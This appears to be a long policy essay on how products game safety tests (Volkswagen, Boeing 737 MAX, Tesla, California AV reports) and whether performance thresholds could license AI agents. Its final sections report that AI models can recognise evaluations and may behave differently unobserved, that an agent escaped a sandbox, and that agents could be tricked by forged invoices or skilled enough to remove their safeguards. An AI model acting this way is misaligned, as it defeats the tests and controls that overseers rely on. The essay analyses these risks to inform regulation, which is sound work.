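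Engineers exposed the software by accident. Road measurements in Europe had found high NOx emissions, and the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hoped American models would show European legislators that diesels could be clean, according to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the testers. In spring 2013 a team from West Virginia University tested two Volkswagens and a BMW in the laboratory and on the road. The results appeared in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014). On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much NOx as the standard allowed and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The BMW mostly stayed within the standard, so the high emissions were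 not inherent to diesel engines.

Volkswagen attributed the results to technical faults and announced a voluntary recall in December 2014. California's air regulator retested the repaired cars and found little improvement on the road. The company admitted that it had gamed the emissions tests on 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the university's report, when regulators were refusing to approve its 2016 models.

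More laboratory tests would not have helped, because a car that detects the test will pass however many times it is tested. A maximum failure rate calculated from successful trials is valid only if the trials resemble real use. Test results can also differ from real use without any deceit. Submunitions that had done well on test ranges, for example, failed far more often in Lebanon.

Diesels from other manufacturers also emitted more on the road than in the laboratory. ICCT (2017) reported that light diesel vehicles in 11 major markets emitted an average of 2.3 times the NOx limit in real use, though they had passed their laboratory tests. ICCT later reviewed tests of diesel cars built before 2017 in Europe and found "suspicious" emissions in at least 77% of them. It considers emissions at that level a sign of a probable defeat device, meaning software or equipment that weakens emissions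 controls outside the test. ICCT inferred this from exhaust measurements, not from the software itself, but the sample included about 1,400 tests that government authorities had conducted.

Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass an emissions test in ordinary traffic, with measuring equipment attached to the exhaust, as well as the laboratory test. To allow for the variability of road tests, the rules at first let a diesel emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 mg of NOx per kilometre, or 168 mg. From 2020 the allowance fell to 1.43 times the limit, or 114 mg.

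Before the change, ICCT (2014) had analysed 97 road trips by 15 modern diesels, covering 6,400 km. The cars emitted an average of 560 mg/km of NOx, about seven times the limit. A car emitting that much would have needed a 70% cut to pass even the first version of the road test. Roadside sensors in several European cities have since recorded much lower NOx from diesels approved under the new rules than from the previous generation.

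The road test can be gamed too, because a manufacturer can design for the temperatures, altitudes and driving styles that the rules count as a valid trip and neglect the rest. Volkswagen repaired its European cars with a software update that kept one of the main NOx controls fully effective only between 15 and 33°C. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such software was itself a prohibited defeat device, since much of Europe is colder than 15°C for much of the year.

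*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report from the UK's AI Security Institute, says that some AI models can also recognise when they are being evaluated. Any permission based on test behaviour assumes that the machine will behave the same way afterwards. That assumption is less safe if the machine can recognise a test, even if it has not yet behaved differently. A law could forbid Volkswagen's test-detecting software because engineers wrote it deliberately, but a trained model may acquire the same ability without anyone intending it.

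### California's disengagement reports

From 2014 until 2026, companies testing automated cars in California had to report disengagements, times when the system stopped driving or the safety driver took over. Journalists ranked the companies by miles driven per disengagement. No permit depended on the ranking, but investors and the public read it as a measure of safety.

A company's disengagement rate depended heavily on what it chose to count. The rules covered technology failures and takeovers needed for safety, which left room for judgement. In its first report, Google counted 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. It left out routine takeovers and used simulations to work out what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. Apple at first counted almost everything and reported a disengagement about once a mile. In mid-2018 it began to count only "important" ones, and its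 figure rose to about 2,000 miles per disengagement, a bigger improvement than any software update could plausibly have produced.

A company could also improve its score by driving on easy roads, or by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before taking over. Suppose two companies use identical software. One tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and they do so every 100 miles, while the other's drivers take over every 10,000 miles. The second company's score is a hundred times better, although its testing is more dangerous for everyone else on the road.

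The state's mileage figures were misleading too, because they covered testing but not commercial service. Reported test miles fell from 9.1 million in 2023 to 4.5 million in 2024. SFCTA thought this was probably because Waymo had moved more of its driving into commercial service, where it did not have to report mileage to the DMV. The Public Utilities Commission collected data on commercial rides, but companies redacted much of it, and some of their confidentiality claims had been "under review" for more than three years.

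The California DMV's 2026 rules replaced disengagement reports with two kinds of report. For cars with a safety driver, companies now report takeovers in response to a system failure. For driverless cars, they report vehicles that get stuck in traffic. Each report of a system failure must give the time, the place and the cause, with the cause explained in plain language. Standard templates define every field. Reports of stuck vehicles must include the vehicle identification number so that officials can track each car over its working life.

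This removes most of the noise, but it may also remove some of the most useful events, because only malfunctions count as system failures. If a car with no faulty parts misjudges a cyclist's path and the driver grabs the wheel, the company could argue that nothing malfunctioned and not report the takeover. The company still decides what counts, though the department can now ask for details of a particular incident.

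Reports of hard braking leave less to judgement, because a computer can find every case in which the car met the thresholds for deceleration, duration and loss of speed. Companies had argued that a low threshold would catch harmless manoeuvres and mislead the public, and the department excluded slower roads in response. A company could still avoid reports by tuning its cars to brake just below the threshold. At 35 mph, a car that brakes at 4.9 m/s², just under the reportable rate, needs about 25 m to stop, compared with 16 m at 7.6 m/s². The company would have a cleaner record, but its cars would hit more of the things that appear suddenly in front of them. There is no evidence that any company has done this, but a regulator should check any fall in hard braking against the collision reports.

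### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. A system on the aircraft called MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down if the nose seemed to be rising too steeply. It acted without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor at a time. In both crashes, a false reading from that sensor activated MCAS repeatedly, and the crews could not overcome it.

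The FAA had certified the design, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking. US law lets the agency authorise a manufacturer's staff to assess compliance on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. At the start of the programme, the agency delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing. By late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

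Delegation makes practical sense because Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than the agency's did. But they worked for the company whose product they were judging. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived potential "undue pressure". A House of Representatives committee published the survey in its 2020 report on the crashes.

Boeing also had a strong reason to keep MCAS inconspicuous. It wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX after a short computer course, and it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required training in a simulator. The regulator lacked several important facts:

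- **The system had become more powerful.** Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual manoeuvres at high speed. In March 2016 it extended the system to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The FAA group that set training requirements did not learn of this, and it agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.
- **Pilots might react too slowly.** The safety analysis assumed that a pilot would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. In a Boeing simulator, one test pilot took more than ten and judged the result "catastrophic". The House committee found that some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this and did not pass it on.
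- **A warning did not work.** An alert that should have shown when the aircraft's two sensors disagreed was inoperative on most of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in 2017 and told the FAA only after the first crash.

Some of the agency's flight-test staff knew that MCAS now worked at low speed, but the training group, which needed that information, did not. That makes the failure harder to blame on deceit alone. In 2021, however, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the training group, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. A jury acquitted the one pilot prosecutors charged. In November 2025, a judge dismissed the case against the company at the government's request, under a further settlement.

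Volkswagen cheated a valid test by making its cars behave differently during the test. Boeing's aircraft behaved consistently, but the people assessing it relied on an outdated description and an optimistic assumption about pilots. Any permission based on a safety case could have the same weakness, because the assessor sees mainly what the developer chooses to include.

### Tesla and the definition of an autonomous vehicle

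A company can avoid a performance test if its product falls outside the category the test covers. California requires a permit for a vehicle that can drive without a person's active control or monitoring. Tesla sells a feature, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), that steers, brakes, changes lanes and makes turns on city streets. Tesla tells drivers to supervise it constantly, which makes it a Level 2 driver assistance system.

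In late 2020 a Tesla lawyer told the DMV that the city-streets feature was Level 2 and that Tesla expected its final release to stay there. Meanwhile, its chief executive, Elon Musk, was telling the public that full autonomy was close. In an internal memo that later became public, DMV officials recorded a Tesla engineer's comment that Musk's claims did not match engineering reality. The DMV accepted the Level 2 classification, but in January 2022 it told a state senator that it was reconsidering after seeing software updates, videos of dangerous driving and federal investigations.

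The classification determines which rules apply. A company testing a Level 4 car with a person at the wheel must train that person, hold a permit and report its test miles and system failures. Tesla needs no permit to sell its customers a feature that performs similar manoeuvres, and they supervise it with no special training. For about a decade Tesla has held a Californian permit for testing with a driver, but it has reported hardly any miles under it, and none for 2020 to 2025.

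Tesla's position has some merit, because its drivers are responsible and its cars check whether they are paying attention. If California required a permit for every car whose software could manage a few miles alone, the rule would cover many ordinary lane-keeping systems. The weakness is in the SAE scale, which assigns a level according to the role the designer intends for the driver. Two cars that drive equally well can therefore belong to different levels because their makers describe the driver's job differently. The British self-driving test has a similar weakness, since it also depends on what the feature is meant to do.

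The California DMV challenged Tesla's advertising instead of requiring a permit. In 2022 it accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and an administrative judge agreed in late 2025. The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The department gave Tesla time to comply, and Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing. In February 2026 the department announced that it would not suspend sales. Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026) also notes this outcome. The case did not change whether Tesla's system needs a permit, and Tesla has sued to overturn the finding that it misled customers.

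The 2026 rules make evasion somewhat harder. The California DMV may now consider the manufacturer's demonstrations, reports by other regulators and media coverage, as well as the company's own account, when it decides whether a vehicle is autonomous. A company that avoids the permit is also at a disadvantage, because miles that customers drive with a Level 2 feature do not count toward the 50,000 needed before driverless testing. Tesla's ride service in the San Francisco Bay Area, which began in 2025, had to put an employee at the wheel.

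A more complete answer is to regulate driver assistance as well as autonomous driving. NHTSA can order a recall of a defective system at any level of automation, and in October 2025 it opened an investigation into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports of cars running red lights and breaking other traffic laws. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, requires type approval for advanced driver assistance, so a manufacturer in a country that applies it cannot avoid assessment by choosing the lower level of automation.

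### Tests that the developer cannot prepare for

The most direct defence against a machine that behaves differently under test is to make the timing and method of the test unpredictable to both the machine and its maker. Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported that, a week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA told manufacturers it would add tests designed to find defeat devices, but did not say what those tests were.

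In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of using undisclosed software in about 104,000 diesel Jeeps and Ram trucks, and said its expanded testing had revealed the excess emissions. *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-duty Diesel Passenger Cars*, an independent West Virginia University study by Besch, Chalagalla and Carder, also found that Jeeps emitted 4 to 8 times the standard in town and country driving, and that Ram trucks reached about 25 times the standard on the highway. Fiat Chrysler's American company pleaded guilty to a criminal charge in 2022.

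Secret tests are less fair, because an honest company cannot check beforehand whether it will pass. A regulator can reduce the problem by publishing the range of test conditions and keeping only the particular cases secret. The IDx-DR trial worked in much the same way, since the company knew the accuracy it needed but never saw the patients' images. The regulator also has to keep paying for new test cases, because a company can train its software on any staged scenario or set of images it has seen.

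Tests in normal use need less secrecy because the conditions already vary. Their main drawback is that the same car gives different results on different drives even when nobody cheats, so the EU still lets a diesel exceed the laboratory limit on the road. Testing should also continue after approval. Since 2020, EU law has required each country to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new registrations, and the European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle for breaking the rules.

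### Who pays the assessor

Independent testers address the problem at Boeing, and there is experimental evidence that they make a difference. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the state environmental regulator instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some readings repeated. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

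Assessing an airliner is much harder than measuring smoke, and the FAA delegates some of the work to manufacturers' employees. In 2019 the agency's acting head told the Senate that ending this delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules in 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information, the FAA approves the employees who act on its behalf, and the company can be penalized if a manager interferes with their work.

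The FAA also took over the final inspection of each new 737 MAX in 2019 and began returning part of that work to Boeing in September 2025. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an almost new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. The FAA itself had issued that aircraft's certificate, but an independent inspector at the end of production can't find a fault hidden inside the finished aircraft.

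### Recorders and monitoring in service

A company that controls the account of a crash can leave out the worst part, as Cruise did when it omitted that its vehicle had dragged a pedestrian. A tamper-resistant recorder limits what the company can leave out. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the recorder in a deployed vehicle to store its sensor data in a read-only format and requires the data to be kept for three years after a collision.

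Such records have proved valuable in aviation. The flight recorder from the first 737 MAX crash showed the aircraft repeatedly pushing its nose down, and nine days after the crash the FAA ordered operators to warn their pilots. But recorders preserve only what the rules specify, cost money, and raise privacy questions, since a car's cameras also film people in the street.

In-service monitoring can reveal a problem even if the company gamed the original test, but it helps only if someone acts on the results. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and the second crash came about three months after the analysis. A regulator could guard against this by deciding in advance what level of estimated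 risk will ground a fleet. Monitoring gathers evidence only while the public is already exposed to the machine, so it cannot replace a test before launch.

### Whistleblowers and criminal penalties

Outsiders may never find a fault that a few engineers know about. In 2021 NHTSA paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer whose information led to penalties against Hyundai and Kia over late and inadequate recalls of faulty engines. The award was 30% of the money the government had collected, the most the law allows. Dyck, Morse and Zingales found in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) that employees of American companies exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often collect a share of what the government recovers, and 14% in other industries.

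Rewards for whistleblowers can attract weak claims, which officials must spend time sorting through. Protecting whistleblowers from dismissal is cheaper but may not be enough. Many people at Volkswagen knew about the software that cheated emissions tests, yet it took a university's road test to expose it. Congress extended whistleblower protection to employees of aircraft manufacturers in 2020, after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

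Criminal liability applies most directly to false or missing safety information. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offence for a company responsible for a self-driving vehicle or its operation to give false or misleading safety information, or to withhold safety information that the law requires. The person the company nominates to answer for its information can also be guilty. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 if the offence is linked to a death or serious injury. A company has a defence if it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The authorisation system has not started, so there is no record yet of how these offences are enforced.

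In vehicle emissions testing, large penalties have not deterred every company, perhaps because some expect not to be caught. Volkswagen paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion in the United States, and courts there and in Germany sent several of its employees to prison. But according to the US Justice Department, the engine maker Cummins fitted defeat devices to Ram trucks up to the 2019 model year, well after the Volkswagen case became world news. Cummins paid $1.675 billion without admitting wrongdoing. If the chance of detection is one in ten, a penalty has to exceed ten times the profit from cheating to make cheating unprofitable on average. A road-testing programme, which raises the chance of detection, may therefore deter more cheating than longer prison sentences would.

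Threats of prosecution can also make engineers reluctant to report honest mistakes, and aviation safety depends on those reports. The British offences reduce that risk by protecting companies that took proper care. The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised vehicle in a way likely to confuse people into thinking it can drive itself. A company could still avoid the self-driving test by describing its product as driver assistance, but it would have to describe the product that way to customers too.

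## Whether the approach could work for general-purpose AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal through a series of actions, such as searching the web, writing code and sending messages. A general-purpose agent can attempt almost any task that a person does at a computer. Companies and legislators already apply thresholds to the models behind these agents. Most of these thresholds impose more conditions on more capable models, whereas those for cars and aircraft allow autonomous operation once the system performs well enough.

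### Thresholds that add restrictions

Sixteen AI companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety policies, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research nonprofit METR, lists twelve that had published one. METR found in its original 2024 review that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards.

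The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to release a model that reaches a set capability threshold before it has safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a case in which the company set the threshold, assessed the model and chose the response itself. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for Astra's training and tests. Many of those runs stayed paused until they met the new standard.

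A company can also rewrite its own policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic substantially changed the policy in February 2026.

The EU's AI Act bases its threshold on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is "presumed to have high impact capabilities" if that number exceeds 10²⁵. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. It can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission decides. Officials can count operations much as arms inspectors count submunitions, but the count is a rough guide to danger. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic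 (2026) warned that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, so a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense.

These thresholds trigger restrictions as a model becomes more capable because they address a different harm from the thresholds for cars. A robotaxi endangers people mainly by driving badly, so improving its driving makes it safer. But a model that is better at finding software flaws can do more damage if a criminal uses it or if it acts against its developer's wishes. An unsupervised agent can cause harm by making mistakes or by competently doing something harmful, and a performance threshold like those for cars addresses only the mistakes.

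### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues (2025) proposed certificates that limit how independently an agent may operate in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. The paper grades agents on five levels by the user's role. At Level 1 the user is an operator who assigns the tasks, and at Level 2 a collaborator. At Level 3 the agent asks the user for advice, and at Level 4 for approval. At Level 5 the user only observes, with an emergency off switch.

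A certificate would state the highest level of autonomy permitted for an agent with particular technical specifications in a particular environment. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, to show that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. An outside body, which could be a government agency, a company or a nonprofit such as METR, would run private tests before issuing the certificate. If the developer gave the agent a new tool or moved it to a new environment, it would have to renew the certificate.

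Feng and colleagues suggest measuring an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its success rate reaches a threshold *T* on all the main tasks, it counts as Level 5. Otherwise a person gives more help in each round, starting with approvals, until the agent reaches *T*.

They give no value for *T*, although an agent's level depends on it. Suppose an agent completes 85% of tasks of each type alone and 96% when a person approves its actions. It is a Level 5 agent if *T* is 80% and a Level 4 agent if *T* is 95%. The evaluation measures how much help the agent needs to succeed, but not how much damage it does when it fails. A legislature that wanted to require certificates would have to choose *T* for each kind of work and add a limit on harm.

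There is no standard way to measure an AI agent's autonomy, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). Without one, governments might apply the same rules to very different agents.

### Licences modelled on aircraft and drugs

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) argued for FAA-style regulation of AI, in which the government would block the release of models that fail its standards. Anthropic's more detailed framework, published the same month, would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three.

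An independent evaluator would then review the company's risk assessment. If either the company or the evaluator found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", a government agency could seek fines or a ban on further releases. Anthropic offered several versions of this power, including one that would require the agency to go to court.

According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Anthropic's later draft bill would let the government block only models that could cause at least $1 billion of damage or kill or injure 50 or more people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the US Commerce Department would report such a danger within 72 hours, and a federal judge would decide whether to stop the release.

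As TechSpot describes it, the draft specifies the size of the harm but not its probability. EASA specifies both for each kind of bad touchdown. Without a specified probability, the judge would have to decide whether a one-in-a-million chance of a billion-dollar attack is enough to block a model.

The draft would also let a company pay its evaluator, as long as the evaluator stayed independent. Anthropic's June framework had warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the most lenient evaluator, and suggested assigning highly rated evaluators at random. Random assignment was part of the reform that reduced false pollution reports in Gujarat.

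Agents could receive narrower licences, modelled on drug approval. A regulator approves a drug for a stated use after trials in progressively larger groups, and could likewise approve an agent task by task. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other uses, but they are trained to judge when that is sensible. Someone who asks a bookkeeping agent for legal advice may lack the training to judge this, so a narrow licence would need technical limits that stop the agent from doing other work.

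### Power to stop a training run

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei rejected a general pause but outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that government agencies, or organisations they license, would do the testing. The government could block "the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" if safety had not improved to match, but an agency would still have to define those thresholds.

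Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, called this "something close to a license to train", because the agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. Amodei had also considered limiting the compute that companies use for capabilities research. He now prefers capability thresholds, Parekh explained, because they reward companies for making models safer, whereas a compute limit only slows companies down. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, wrote that the proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

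Anthropic has begun a small voluntary version of the speed limit. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve later models. Like California's test miles, the wait does not require a minimum level of performance.

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day. Companies would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of eight means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain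 as a choice among eight equally likely next words. Perplexity is precise, but it doesn't measure what an agent would do with access to a bank account.

The proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or provide a penalty. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed it as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

### A threshold for an agent that pays invoices

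None of these proposals contains a worked-out performance threshold for a particular job, but one is not hard to construct. Suppose a wholesaler wants an agent to pay its suppliers without a clerk approving each payment. The agent compares every invoice with the order and the delivery record, pays if they match, and refers the rest to a clerk. With invented figures, the rules might be:

1. The agent may pay only known suppliers, into bank accounts that a person has confirmed, and no more than £5,000 per invoice.
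2. An error is a payment of the wrong amount, to the wrong supplier, or for a bill already paid.
3. An audit finds that clerks make one error in 500 payments. The agent must make fewer than one in 1,000.
4. In a trial, the agent proposes 10,000 payments while clerks still make the real ones. Auditors work out the correct payments without seeing the agent's answers. The agent passes if it has made no more than four errors.
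5. The permission covers one version of the model, its tools and its instructions. A new version must pass again on invoices its developer has not seen.

An agent with a true error rate of one in 1,000 would average ten errors in the trial and have a 3% chance of passing. An agent with a fifth of that error rate would have a 95% chance. If the wholesaler receives 2,000 suitable invoices a month, the trial takes five months, whereas measuring a fleet's death rate can take decades. After approval, an agent that made one error per 1,000 payments would make about two a month, together costing at most £10,000.

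The auditors could then check 200 random payments a month. If the error rate rose to 2%, they would have a 98% chance of finding at least one error in the first month. If it only doubled to one in 500, the chance would be about one in three, so a small deterioration could go unnoticed for some time.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, and a dishonest supplier could break that assumption. If the supplier found wording that made the agent overpay, the supplier could use it in hundreds of invoices the next day. The auditors should therefore try to deceive the agent with forged invoices, and the bank should enforce a daily limit that the agent cannot change.

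The wholesaler can choose the performance threshold itself if only its own money is at risk. A legislature has more reason to set one when errors would harm other people, such as when an agent pays out pensions.

### Why an open-ended agent is harder to test

The wholesaler might also give the agent its email, its contracts and a web browser, and tell it to cut costs. Most of the conditions that made the invoice test possible would then no longer hold.

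| What a threshold relies on | Automatic landing | Invoice agent | Cost-cutting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bounded domain | Stated runways, winds and weights | Matching invoices up to £5,000 | Almost anything a person can do at a computer |
| A countable harm | Touchdowns outside set limits | Wrong payments | Lost money, broken contracts, leaked data and much else |
| A human baseline | Landings by hand | Clerks paying the same invoices | A buyer, a lawyer or a programmer, depending on the task |
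| A stable version | An approved design | A fixed model, tools and instructions | New tools and information as the work changes |

Some harms would also take years to appear. Cancelling an insurance policy looks like a saving until the warehouse burns down.

Even where testers can count the errors, the overall error rate depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent makes errors in 0.1% of invoices and 10% of contract negotiations. If negotiations are 1% of its work, its overall error rate is about 0.2%. If they are half of its work, the rate is about 5%, although the agent has not changed. A tester can draw a representative sample of a wholesaler's invoices, but not of everything that future users might ask for.

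Licensing each task separately would solve part of this problem, much as Utah limits its AI prescriber to listed medicines. But permissions can interact. An agent may be safe when it only reads email or only pays invoices, yet one that does both could be tricked by a fraudulent email into making a payment. Testers would have to examine combinations of permissions, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten tools can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three.

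Agents are already good enough at paid work to make these questions practical. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

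That is a large gain in 13 months, but nearly six projects in ten still fell short. A regulator also can't use the score alone to decide which projects to permit. An agent that scores 41% might always succeed on the same 41% of projects and always fail on the rest, or it might have a 41% chance of success on every project. In the first case, a regulator could license the agent for the work it always does well. In the second, the regulator could not rely on it for any project.

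Long tasks require much greater reliability at each step. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. To raise that chance to 99%, it would have to get each step right about 99.99% of the time. Agents can sometimes notice and correct their own mistakes, which improves the odds, but Feng and colleagues warn that simple errors can compound when no user intervenes.

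A high benchmark score doesn't establish how much supervision an agent needs. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify agents, distinguishes capability from autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts without its user's involvement. A developer can require a highly capable agent to get approval at every step, or let a much less capable one run unsupervised.

### What a threshold would gain and what it might miss

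A performance threshold rewards developers for proving that their agents are reliable, whereas a ban on unsupervised agents gives a careful developer no advantage over a careless one. Political institutions also move slowly, as Amodei argued in his June essay by comparing them to Tolkien's Treebeard. With a threshold, the legislature would not have to pass a new law for each model, because the invoice test could stay the same through many generations of models.

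However, a flexible law doesn't guarantee that anyone will write the tests. In 2012, California made driverless operation conditional on safety, but it still has no numerical standard. The benefit is most convincing for common tasks, such as bookkeeping, where one test could serve thousands of companies.

A certificate can give false assurance. A manager who knows that an agent is certified for invoices may stop checking its contracts too. The certificate may also rest on a hurried test. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a proposed US framework that would require an evaluation by CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, before release. CAISI could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The rule's strength would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity to keep up.

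A law can avoid this by withholding permission until the test is complete, as aviation authorities do. An understaffed agency would then delay good products as well as bad ones, so the law would also need to fund enough testers.

The cost of testing could keep small developers out of the market. Checking 10,000 invoices at five minutes each takes 833 hours, or about five months' work for one auditor, and this costs a developer with ten customers as much as one with ten million. Anthropic's proposal exempts smaller companies from its catastrophic-risk tests, which protects competition but could leave out a small company with a dangerous model. For ordinary tasks, governments could reduce the burden by paying for shared tests and keeping the answers secret. That seems better than a lower standard for small developers, because a wrong payment costs the victim the same amount no matter who built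 the agent.

**Misaligned behaviour.** Some models can already tell when they are being evaluated, so an agent might make 10,000 correct payments under observation and act differently when nobody is checking. According to Constantin, OpenAI said it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it.

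Regulators can respond by testing the limits around an agent as well as the agent itself. The bank's daily limit restricts the loss whatever the agent is trying to do. Monitoring can add protection. Under the safeguards OpenAI described in August, detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

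Outside limits work well for an invoice agent because the bank controls them, but they are much less reliable for an agent skilled enough at hacking to remove them. A regulator would also need a capability threshold for such an agent, and would have to withdraw its permission if tests showed it could defeat its safeguards, however few errors it had made in its assigned work.
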